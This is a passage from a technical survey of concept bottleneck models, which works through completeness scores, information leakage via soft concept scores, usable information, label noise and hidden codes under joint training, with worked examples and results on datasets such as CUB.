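The denominator is the information about the task in the labels and the input together, and the numerator is the information in the labels alone. Since I(y; c, x) = I(y; c) + I(y; x | c), the ratio lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 exactly when the labels are complete. In the example with four species, C is 0.5 when only belly colour is labelled, 0.67 when only beak shape is, and 1 when both are.

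A score of 1 means only that the input adds no information about the task label beyond what the concept labels provide. The concept labels may still not determine the task label, and the input may not contain everything in the concept labels. With both concepts labelled, for example, C is 1 even though the photograph alone supplies only 1.5 of the 2 bits.

Havasi and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models on growing subsets of the CUB concepts. The estimated completeness reached 1 before the accuracy of predicting species from true labels had peaked. They suggest that the later concepts describe things the photographs don't show, such as a belly colour that decides between two species. Such a concept makes the labels more useful without making them more complete. (An estimated score of 1 could also mean that the model used for the estimate failed to extract what the photographs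 still had to offer.)

### The majority of three

In one experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues use a task for which one can calculate all these quantities by hand. The task has three independent concepts, each present half the time. The task label y is 1 if at least two are present. Only the first two concepts, c₁ and c₂, have labels.

| Labels c₁, c₂ | Share of cases | Probability that y = 1 | Uncertainty left about y |
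|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 bits |

When the two labels agree, they settle the majority. When they disagree, the missing concept decides. Before seeing any labels, the uncertainty about y is 1 bit. The labels leave half a bit on average, so

I(y; c) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bit.

The best possible accuracy from the labels is ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 75%, because one can only guess when they disagree.

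Mahinpei and colleagues also report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with y = 1 gets a higher output than a randomly chosen case with y = 0, counting a tie as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. Half of the cases with y = 1 have both labels present, half of the cases with y = 0 have both labels absent, and the labels disagree in all the other cases. The best ranking based on these labels puts the case with y = 1 ahead in every pair except those where both cases have disagreeing labels. Those pairs are a quarter of the total and are all ties, so the AUC is ¾ + ¼ · ½ = 0.875.

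A network that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on the two true labels had an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.875, exactly as calculated. The maximum possible accuracy is 75%, but their paper gives it as about 83%. The paper calculates its figure as ⅔ + ⅓ · ½, assuming that the two labels supply two thirds of the information and that a guess at the third concept is right half of the time. This treats each concept as settling a third of the cases, but the two labels together settle only half. The mistake doesn't weaken the paper's argument, since the lower maximum makes the model's advantage larger.

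The task also shows why a label can add information about y without improving accuracy. Someone who knows only c₁ can guess that y equals c₁ and be right 75% of the time, and learning c₂ as well doesn't raise that figure. But it raises the information about y from 0.19 to 0.5 bit, because it shows which guesses are certain to be right and which have only a 50% chance. A completeness score based on accuracy would therefore be the same with or without c₂.

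Mahinpei and colleagues drew three coordinates from a normal distribution centred on zero and called a concept present if its coordinate was positive. The input was seven features computed from the coordinates. For each coordinate w, one feature was w + sin w, which is positive exactly when w is, so the input determines all three concepts and the task label. Therefore I(y; x | c) is half a bit and C = 0.5.

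They then jointly trained a concept bottleneck model on 2,000 examples, with only two bottleneck units, one for each labelled concept. Its AUC on the task was 0.999, compared with 0.875 from the true labels. A ranking this close to perfect means that the scores supplied nearly all of the missing half bit, which is the maximum under the limit. For every λ up to 0.1, the AUC stayed above 0.98 and accuracy above 90%, but accuracy dropped markedly at larger values.

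Two units can convey three concepts because the label predictor needs the third, missing concept only when the two labelled concepts disagree. For example, both units can output 0.9 when both labelled concepts are present and 0.1 when both are absent. When only the first is present, the units output (0.9, 0.4) if the missing concept is present and (0.6, 0.1) if it is absent. When only the second is present, they output the same scores in reverse order. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and y is 1 exactly when the sum of the two scores exceeds 1.

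Mahinpei and colleagues measured how well each trained unit predicted each concept, to see what the unit contained. A unit that contained only its own concept would have an AUC close to 1 for that concept and 0.5 for the others. They tested the model with two units and two models with three, all trained with λ = 0.1.

| Units measured | Own concept | Other labelled concepts | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
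| Three units, all three concepts labelled | 0.9995–0.9999 | 0.63–0.67 | – |
| Two units, two concepts labelled | 0.97–0.98 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Three units, two concepts labelled (the two named units) | above 0.999 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |

In the two-unit model, both units carried a good deal of information about the missing concept, and they predicted their own concepts slightly less well than the units of the other models did. Adding a free third unit only partly helped, since the named units still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of almost 0.7. The free unit's AUC for the missing concept was 0.4 ± 0.4, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it didn't consistently align with that concept. But an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the ranking is just reversed, and training doesn't fix the direction of a unit without labels. The free unit may therefore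 have tracked the missing concept in more runs than the average AUC suggests.

The model with all three concepts labelled also has impure units, even though its labels determine y and I(y; ĉ | c) is therefore zero. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the definition. By Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, a unit leaks if it reveals more about another concept, or about the task, than its own label does. The three concepts are independent, so a unit that predicts another unit's concept with an AUC of 0.65 is leaking. But the labels together already contain everything the unit reveals about the task, so this kind of leakage can't help the soft scores beat an ideal predictor that uses the labels.

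### Labels that a simple label predictor can't use

So far, we have assumed an ideal label predictor. Real ones are often a single linear layer, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the totals. A linear layer may do better with soft scores than with true labels, even when the labels are complete.

Suppose y is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present (y = c₁ XOR c₂, the "exclusive or"), and that all four combinations are equally common. The labels determine y, so they carry the full 1 bit. A linear rule predicts 1 when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b > 0. To be right in all four cases, it would need

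w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, but also b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the left-hand pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the right-hand pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction. A linear rule on the true labels must therefore misclassify at least one of the four cases, so its accuracy is at most 75%.

Now suppose the concept predictor gives these scores:

| True labels c₁, c₂ | y | Scores | Sum of scores |
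|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.4, 0.9 | 1.3 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. A linear rule that predicts 1 when the sum exceeds 1.25 is now always right. The scores contain no more information than the labels, since each pair of labels has exactly one pair of scores. They encode the same information in a form that lets a straight line separate the answers.

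With probabilities, this works only if at least one score is more than a third away from its label, and the concept loss penalises errors of that size. Logits don't have this restriction. For example, the logits can be (4, 4) when both concepts are present, (−4, −4) when neither is, and (14, −4) or (−4, 14) when only one is. Each probability is then within 0.02 of its label, and the sum of the logits exceeds 9 exactly when y is 1. A linear label predictor that receives logits can therefore solve the task with almost no concept loss.

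Ordinary mutual information can't register this advantage, because it assumes an observer who can use any pattern, however complicated. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited observers. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers that output probabilities. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average log loss that any member can achieve:

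H_V(y | c) = the lowest value, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(y | c).

H_V(y) is the same quantity when the predictor gets no input. Usable information is the difference,

I_V(c → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | c).

Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

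In the XOR example, the best linear classifier by log loss gives y a probability of 0.5 in all four cases, because any weight that helps in one case hurts as much or more in another. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about y, so the labels contain 0 bits of usable information for linear classifiers, although they contain 1 bit in the ordinary sense. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss therefore wouldn't find the linear rule with 75% accuracy. The soft scores contain 1 bit of usable information, since a linear classifier with large enough weights can bring its log loss arbitrarily close to zero.

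Processing can thus create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the original text for someone with unlimited computing power but practically none for an ordinary reader until someone decrypts it. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that features computed from data make existing information more usable without adding any, so the inequality still holds for ordinary mutual information.

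*Data Checklist* also describes a conditional version, which measures what an input adds to already known attributes. If one defines it as a difference between two values of H_V, the balance between what the scores add and what they lose still holds, but the limit on what they can add does not. In the XOR example, the scores add 1 usable bit to labels that are already complete. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information puts many comparisons on one scale, in bits. For a concept bottleneck model, one could compare true labels, soft scores and thresholded predictions this way, as long as the family of label predictors stays the same.

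Training a more flexible label predictor on the true concept labels can show which kind of advantage a model has. In the XOR example, a small network with a hidden layer would reach 100% accuracy from the concept labels, so the soft scores' advantage would disappear. In the majority task, the advantage would remain, because no label predictor can exceed 75% accuracy from two of the three concepts.

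The XOR problem requires a class with several different concept patterns, so it can't arise with CUB's voted labels, which give each species only one. A linear layer can give each species a total equal to the number of its attributes that are present in the input, minus half the number of attributes the species has. The species whose pattern matches exactly always gets the highest total, so the linear label predictor that Koh and colleagues used can identify all 200 species from the true voted labels. The simplicity of a linear layer also explains little of the 20-point advantage that a joint model's soft scores had over the per-image labels. One species can have many patterns in those labels, but Saralajew and colleagues found that a two-layer network and a set of decision trees were only marginally more accurate on them than a linear classifier.

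## How much of the advantage is honest uncertainty or corrected label noise?

Soft scores can beat hard ones even when they measure only the named concept and carry no hidden information. If a branch covers half of a bird's belly, 0.6 may be the best score for "yellow belly", and rounding it to 1 discards the uncertainty. Annotators also make mistakes, and a concept predictor that has learned from thousands of labels can avoid some of them.

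### What exact probabilities contain

Suppose the concept labels are complete. The probability of a task label given the input is then

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x),

where the sum runs over all combinations of concept labels. Neurosymbolic models, which apply fixed logical rules to the concepts that a neural network predicts, rely on the same sum, as van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*.

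If the concepts are also independent given the input, each p(c | x) is the product of p_i for every concept present in the combination and 1 − p_i for every concept absent from it. The separate probabilities are then enough to compute p(y | x), so a model with access to the whole photograph couldn't predict y better. None of this information is leakage, because I(y; ĉ | c) is zero when the labels are complete.

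For example, let y be 1 only if two concepts are both present (y = c₁ AND c₂), and suppose that, given a photograph, each is independently present with probability 0.6. Thresholding turns both scores into 1, so the AND rule predicts y = 1, which is right 0.6 · 0.6 = 36% of the time. With the probabilities, we would predict y = 0 and be right 64% of the time. The problem gets worse with more concepts. Seven concepts with a probability of 0.9 each are all present only 48% of the time, but thresholding still turns every score into 1.

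A label predictor trained on thresholded predictions can learn how reliable they are, but only on average. Suppose half of the photographs are blurred and half are sharp, and both concepts get a probability of 0.6 in the blurred ones and 0.95 in the sharp ones. The thresholded predictions are (1, 1) for every photograph, and y is 1 for about 63% of them, so the label predictor can do no better than always predicting 1. With the probabilities, it can predict 0 for blurred photographs and 1 for sharp ones, which is right 77% of the time.

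The label predictor also has to combine the probabilities correctly. The linear rule c₁ + c₂ > 1.5 computes AND perfectly from concept labels. But if both probabilities are 0.72, the rule predicts 0, even though y is 1 with probability 0.52. The hard model of Havasi and colleagues avoids this error by averaging outputs, as in the sum above.

### Concepts that depend on each other

Separate probabilities can be insufficient when the concepts aren't independent given the input. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light whose red and green lights can't be on together. Suppose one photograph shows that exactly one light is on, but glare hides which one. In a second photograph, fog hides a broken signal whose lights switch on and off independently. Let y be 1 if exactly one light is on.

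| Photograph | Separate probabilities | Red only | Green only | Both | Neither | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fog | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The photographs have the same separate probabilities, so a label predictor that receives nothing else can't distinguish them. If the two lights were never on together in any photograph, the separate probabilities would be enough for a trained label predictor. The probability that neither light is on would be 1 minus the sum of the two separate probabilities, so they would determine the whole distribution. But a model that multiplied them as if the lights were independent would still get the distribution wrong.

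Multiplying can also distort training. If a model learns only from the rule that the lights can't both be on, it maximises 1 − p(red) · p(green). It can reach the maximum of 1 only by giving one of the lights a probability of zero, even if nothing in the image justifies that. Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, were different, without giving it labels for the digits themselves. All 20 runs solved the task, but 11 confidently read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. A model that predicted the digits as a pair could instead give each of the two consistent readings a probability of 0.5.

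Concept bottleneck models are less prone to this problem because their concept labels identify each digit. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) also points out that independence is a modelling choice, and that many neurosymbolic models let concepts depend on one another.

In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), the concept predictor instead computes an average logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the logits vary together, for each input. The model draws many sets of logits from the corresponding normal distribution, converts each set to probabilities and draws a 0 or 1 for every concept. It then averages the label predictor's outputs over these draws. For the glare photograph, the model could give the two logits a large spread and make one the negative of the other, so that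 nearly every draw has exactly one light on.

Bird attributes have similar dependencies. If a photograph could show either of two species, the attributes that distinguish them vary together. Sampling each attribute separately can produce a combination that neither species has.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared their model, which captures dependencies between concepts, with one that treats concepts as independent. Both pass zeros and ones to the label predictor. Modelling the dependencies raised accuracy from 67.7% to 69.9% on CUB and from 69.7% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On artificial data, the gain was 0.6 percentage points. An autoregressive model, which predicts each concept from the input and the concepts before it, reached 69.2% on CUB. Representing uncertainty about which concepts occur together therefore seems to add about two percentage points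 of accuracy on these image datasets, and perhaps less, because joint training also lets the label loss influence the concept distributions.

Other models represent uncertainty without modeling correlations between concepts. The probabilistic concept bottleneck model of 2023 describes each concept by a normal distribution over vectors. Zhang and colleagues compare the soft scores with a typical yes-or-no pattern for each class and accept every class whose pattern is close enough. If no pattern is close enough, the model gives no answer, which happened for 53% of CUB test photographs.

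### Learning the truth from wrong labels

Suppose a concept is present in half of the images, every image clearly shows whether it is, and y equals this true state. Annotators flip 20% of the concept labels at random. A label then predicts y correctly 80% of the time and carries

I(y; c) = 1 − H(0.2) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bit,

where H(0.2) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 20%.

A concept predictor that learns from enough of these labels won't reproduce the flips on new images, because nothing in an image predicts them. It minimises its concept loss by giving a score of 0.8 to images with the concept and 0.2 to images without it. These two scores identify the true state, so they predict y perfectly and carry the full 1 bit. The predictor's thresholded predictions are always right, but they appear only 80% accurate when measured against the noisy labels.

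By the usual formula, the scores leak 0.722 bit, even though they contain only information about the concept. Thresholding turns 0.8 into 1 and 0.2 into 0, so this advantage remains. Saralajew and colleagues found a 20-point advantage over CUB's per-image labels, and about three quarters of it remained after thresholding. Graded doubt can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the advantage, and corrected label noise could account for part of the rest.

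In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each CUB concept label with a fixed probability to test how well models recover from these errors. Without added noise, the independently trained model had 96.5% concept accuracy and 74.3% task accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, independent and sequential | Task accuracy, independent | Task accuracy, sequential | Concept accuracy, joint | Task accuracy, joint |
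|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the concept predictor shared by independent and sequential training still predicted 91.6% of concepts correctly, so it had corrected much of the noise. But its remaining errors were concentrated in the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than average. It was right 66.5% of the time on these and 99.0% of the time on the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the label predictor were all in this less accurate group. This helps explain how a 5-point drop in concept accuracy could lead to a 24-point drop in task accuracy.

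Sequential training recovered 9 of those points with the same concept predictor. Its label predictor learned from scores that already had much of the noise removed, and it could also learn which scores to trust. Joint training recovered another 10 points, but its concept accuracy was 13 points lower. Better correction of label noise would have made the concept predictions more accurate, so it can't explain this gain. The joint model's scores probably carried information about the species in some other way.

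A concept predictor can average out only errors that the image doesn't predict. If crowdworkers regularly mark rufous bellies as red, the predictor will learn to do the same. Park and colleagues also had ChatGPT label the CUB concepts for each species. ChatGPT's labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them reached a task accuracy of 68.5%. These labels were the same for every bird of a species, so the model could learn the errors too. A wrong description can identify a species as well as a correct one if no other species shares it.

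Training can also make correct labels wrong. Developers often crop training photographs at random, which may cut off a bird's belly but leave the label "white underparts" in place. The concept predictor then has to infer the belly's colour from the rest of the bird. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the concept loss to make models less sensitive to such errors. The model draws a yes or no from its own predicted probability and learns from a label only when the draw disagrees with that label.

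On CUB, this raised task accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. The researchers then flipped some of the labels, from 10% of those the annotators had been most confident about to 40% of those they had been least confident about. With these labels, the new loss gave 79.3% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the usual cross-entropy loss. When the researchers blocked out the bird in one photograph, the cross-entropy model gave "white underparts" a probability of 0.01, while the new model gave it 0.53, which better reflects that the underparts weren't visible.

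Still, the new loss doesn't generally produce exact probabilities. In the example with 20% flipped labels, the average update that Penaloza and colleagues derive would settle at 2/3 instead of 0.8 for images with the concept, and at 1/3 for images without it. A label predictor could still recover y from these scores, but they would no longer match the frequency of the noisy labels and would be even further from the true state.

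### Graded annotations from people

Annotators cannot express doubt with a yes-or-no label, so comparing such labels with soft scores partly compares two formats. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, collected graded labels instead. They asked 89 people to annotate two CUB photographs each. For each of 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape, participants selected the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 of these annotations.

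Human probabilities aren't exact either. On average, participants underestimated the probability of unlikely attributes and overestimated that of likely ones, perhaps because it was easier to leave out an unlikely option or round up to 100%. Collins and colleagues compared these answers with the original annotations averaged over each species, so some apparent errors may reflect reasonable doubt about a hidden body part.

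The original CUB annotations also include certainty ratings, but only "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". A model can only use "probably" as a number, and the choice of number strongly affected how much these annotations helped when Collins and colleagues used them to correct a model's concepts. A single rating also doesn't show which options the annotator was unsure about. For example, someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded.

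Models trained only on yes-or-no labels performed poorly when people entered graded values. Training on graded labels helped, though too much uncertainty in those labels made the models worse. With the CUB-S annotations, some corrections turned a wrong species prediction into a right one, and others turned a right prediction into a wrong one. Replacing yes-or-no labels with human probabilities can therefore close the gap to soft scores only if the label predictor is able to use those probabilities.

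Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, measured the value of certainty more directly. They gave language models the attributes that annotators had seen in a CUB photograph, with and without the annotators' certainty ratings, and asked which of seven to nine species the photograph showed. The ratings raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, by 2 to 8 points. The models had no training on this task, so they couldn't have learned a hidden code in the ratings. They probably did better because they gave less weight to doubtful attributes.

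The gains were larger, at 6 to 26 points, on photographs of four kinds of places, where the attributes and their scores came from an image model. Attaching the scores to the wrong attributes removed most or all of the benefit. But this experiment favours soft scores, because the list always contained the ten highest-scoring attributes out of 20, even if some of them hardly fitted the photograph. Without the scores, the language model could not identify the poor matches, which a threshold might have removed.

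### Why calibration doesn't settle the matter

A concept predictor is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the images scored 0.8 have the concept. In the comparison by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, modelling dependencies reduced the average gap between scores and frequencies on CUB from 2.4 to 1.9 percentage points. One might take a small gap as evidence that the scores express only doubt about the concepts.

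A concept score can be perfectly calibrated even if it depends only on the task label. Suppose 90% of birds in one species and 80% in another have black wings. A concept predictor that gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 for every bird of the first species and 0.8 for every bird of the second is perfectly calibrated. But because the score depends only on the species, it would be the same if the bird in the photograph had white wings.

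Requiring the exact probability given the image would rule this out, since the score would have to use everything the image shows about the wings. But even an exact probability can reveal other features of the image. Suppose annotators examined the birds directly, and half of the birds have black wings. Half of the photographs were taken in daylight and half at dusk, and y records which. In daylight the wings are clearly visible, so the exact probability is 0 or 1. At dusk their colour can't be seen, so the probability is 0.5.

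| Photograph | Concept label | Exact probability | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, black wings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Daylight, other wings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dusk, black wings | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dusk, other wings | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The concept label carries no information about y, because black wings are equally common in both kinds of photograph. The score always determines y, so it leaks 1 bit. It is also the correct score for the concept, so the advantage is both honest uncertainty and leakage.

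### Averaging yes-or-no votes

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tries to keep this kind of uncertainty while removing information about where an input lies relative to the decision surface. It uses Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random units of a neural network during training, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them, and developers normally turn it off afterward. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network many times on the same input, with different units switched off each time.

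In the proposed method, each run gives a thresholded prediction, and the concept's score is the share of runs that predict the concept is present. The score falls between 0 and 1 when the input is close to the decision surface, because the runs give different predictions there. Far from the surface, all runs give the same prediction, so the score is exactly 0 or 1 and doesn't show how far away the input is.

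The paper tests this on its artificial "blobs" data, which include the four separate clusters described earlier. In two of the datasets, neither the concept nor uncertainty about it helps predict the task label. In the other two, the clusters with and without the concept overlap for one of the task labels, so uncertainty about the concept does help. A three-nearest-neighbour classifier again predicted the task label from each kind of score.

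| Clusters | Thresholded, one run without dropout | Thresholded, averaged | Soft, one run without dropout | Soft, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| Concept never present | 47.4% | 48.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Slight overlap for one task label | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Full overlap for one task label | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Averaging the votes kept accuracy near 50%, as intended, on the datasets with no useful uncertainty about the concepts. With full overlap, it raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%. By the definition I(y; ĉ | c), this gain is also leakage, because the concept labels there don't help predict the task label. The paper uses "leakage" only for information unrelated to uncertainty about the concept.

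The order of thresholding and averaging matters. When the researchers averaged soft predictions without thresholding them first, accuracy on the separate clusters was still 83.7%, because each soft prediction depends on the distance from the decision surface and averaging doesn't remove that dependence. Similarly, on the handwritten digits with no 3s or 4s, averaged soft predictions distinguished odd from even digits with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for averaged votes. The paper therefore recommends averaging votes.

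But the share of yes votes measures how often the runs disagree, not the probability of the concept. If every run gives a concept a probability of 0.6, every vote is yes and the score is 1, even though the image is ambiguous. In the AND example, the model would then predict y = 1 and be right 36% of the time, just as with ordinary thresholding. Averaged votes can also still leak some information about position, because the share of yes votes changes gradually with distance near the decision surface. With enough runs, a label predictor could use it to tell nearby points apart.

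## Which training and design choices put more task information into the scores?

Joint training adjusts the concept predictor to reduce both the concept loss and the label loss. If the concept labels leave out information the task needs, the predictor can lower the total loss by encoding that information in its scores. Other choices, such as the list of concepts and the form of the scores, affect how much this encoding reduces the label loss and how much it increases the concept loss.

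### The price of a hidden code

In the cat-and-dog example, the label predictor tells the animals apart by a small gap between the "fur" and "tail" scores. Joint training can produce this gap by widening a tiny chance difference. Early on, the fur score for cats might happen to be slightly higher than the tail score. A label predictor that subtracts the tail score from the fur score then recognises cats slightly better than by guessing. Raising the fur score of cats now lowers the label loss, so the next updates to the concept predictor widen the gap. In sequential training, the label predictor can use a chance gap but can't widen it, because the concept predictor is frozen.

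Havasi and colleagues point out that these small shifts make the concept loss only slightly worse while the label loss falls a lot, and that a λ below 1 tilts the balance further. One can put numbers on this. Training losses usually use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. Suppose the model signals a missing yes-or-no fact through a concept that is present, scoring it 0.99 if the fact is true and 0.90 if it is false. If both cases are equally common, the average concept loss is

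½ (−ln 0.99 − ln 0.90) ≈ 0.058 nats.

Always scoring the concept 0.99 would cost 0.010 nats, so the code costs about 0.048. In the majority-of-three task, the two labelled concepts leave out half a bit of information about the answer, which is 0.347 nats. If the label predictor can read the code, the label loss falls by that amount, and the code pays whenever

0.048 λ < 0.347, or λ < 7.3.

A model that used the code only when the two labels disagree would incur half the penalty, so the limit would be about 15. Koh and colleagues' best bird model used λ = 0.01, far below either limit.

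A model can make the code cheaper by moving both scores closer to 1.

| Scores for the two cases | Extra concept loss (nats) | Gap between probabilities | Gap between logits | Code pays for λ below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 0.999 or 0.99 | 0.0045 | 0.009 | 2.3 | 77 |
| 0.9999 or 0.999 | 0.00045 | 0.0009 | 2.3 | 770 |

A label predictor that receives probabilities needs much larger weights to read the codes that add less concept loss, and large weights take longer to learn. With logits, the gap hardly changes, so the code in the last row is about as easy to read as the one in the first, though it adds only a hundredth as much concept loss. There is therefore no fixed value of λ above which codes stop reducing the total loss.

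The trade-off is different if the model passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor and averages the predictor's outputs over the possible concept vectors. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, the averaged output can differ by at most 0.09 between the two cases. When the fact determines the label, the best label predictor can then reduce the label loss by only 0.048 nats, exactly the amount the code adds to the concept loss. The code therefore lowers the total loss only when λ is below 1.

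Park varied λ in a model of this kind on CIFAR-10, and the results fit this calculation surprisingly well. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 raised task accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%. On the test images, the label loss fell by 0.084 nats and the concept loss rose by 0.11. Together, these changes increase the total loss at λ = 1 but reduce it at λ = 0.3, where the rise in concept loss adds only 0.033. Concept accuracy stayed at about 86.5%, so the change could not be detected from it. Some of the gain may have come from predicting the most useful concepts better at the expense of others, rather than from a hidden code.

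### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues tested how four choices affect leakage: a low λ, scores that can express more than the labels, missing concepts, and a label predictor too simple for the task. They measured how much more information each concept's score carries than its label about the task and about the other concepts. They counted one kind of model as leaking more than another if at least one of these two measures was clearly higher and neither was clearly lower. Because they examined one concept at a time, their measures can be positive even when all the labels together determine the task label. Their "leakage" is therefore broader than I(y; ĉ | c).

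The experiments used five datasets. One is a table of numbers with the majority-of-three task. dSprites and 3dshapes contain computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The other two are CUB and HAM10K. HAM10K contains skin-lesion images with 18 concepts, and the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones.

Leakage was highest at low λ. In a small example with two concepts, the task label was 1 if at least one was present. At λ = 0.01, the scores for one concept were distributed more like the task label than like the concept. Raising λ reduced leakage, but not to zero, and the minimum depended on the dataset and the form of the scores. This would be expected if some of the leakage doesn't come from the label loss, since even sequential training produces scores that vary with an input's position.

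Raising λ beyond about 10 sometimes did harm. On the tabular data, only three of five training runs at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50 exceeded 90% task accuracy. On 3dshapes, leakage in the models that used probabilities rose well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues attribute these failures to the concept loss outweighing the task loss, and recommend using their measures to find a suitable range of λ for each model.

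Models that passed logits to the label predictor had a higher minimum leakage than models that passed probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. The table of how much each code adds to the concept loss suggests that this is because logits keep a code readable even when the concept loss forces the probabilities close to 0 or 1. At low λ, both kinds of model leaked about equally, because the concept loss has so little weight that models can use even the codes that add more to it.

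Parisini and colleagues studied missing concepts by removing part of each concept list. They studied label predictors that are too simple by using a linear one and adding products of concepts to the tasks, since a linear layer can't compute these products directly. Before training the concept bottleneck models, they checked how accurate a label predictor could be when given the true concept labels. With all the concepts and the original tasks, it reached at least 99.9% accuracy on every dataset.

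| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy from the kept labels | Linear accuracy on the altered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, majority of three | 2 of 3 | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 65.5% | 85.9% |
| CUB | 22 of 112 | 83.6% | – |
| HAM10K | 10 of 18 | 84.0% | – |

The tabular figure for missing concepts is close to the 79% accuracy that theory predicts. The three concepts are slightly correlated in these data, so the two remaining labels agree in about 58% of cases, and guessing is right in about half of the rest.

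Models with incomplete concept lists leaked more than those with complete lists in 14 of 15 comparisons, in which each dataset was tested at a low, an intermediate and a high λ. At low λ, their task accuracy was about the same as with the full list, so the scores made up for the missing labels. At high λ, task accuracy fell, as expected if the concept loss makes the missing information harder to replace.

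A label predictor that was too simple increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally didn't prevent this. In such cases, the scores may contain no more task information than all the labels together, but they can encode it in a form that a linear layer can use, as in the XOR example. People often choose a linear label predictor because its weights are easy to read, but if the task isn't linear in the concepts, that choice can make the scores harder to interpret.

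The tabular part of this experiment is doubtful. The published formula for the altered task is

y = 1 if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2.

This is the same as requiring c₃ and at least one of the other two concepts. A linear rule computes it perfectly, for example by predicting 1 when c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ > 2.5. Given the reported 68.7%, either the experiment used a different formula or training failed to find a good linear predictor. The dSprites and 3dshapes results don't depend on this formula.

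### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models, a design from 2022, represent each concept by a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single score. For each concept, the network computes a vector v⁺ for "present", a vector v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

v = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻.

To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, so that the label predictor receives v⁺ or v⁻ unmixed.

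The concept loss applies only to p. The network computes both vectors from the image, so two photographs of black-winged birds can have different v⁺ vectors for "black wings", and the label predictor can use the difference to identify the species. The vectors can also hold far more of this information. Parisini and colleagues used vectors of 16 numbers, which gives the label predictor 1,792 numbers for CUB's 112 concepts.

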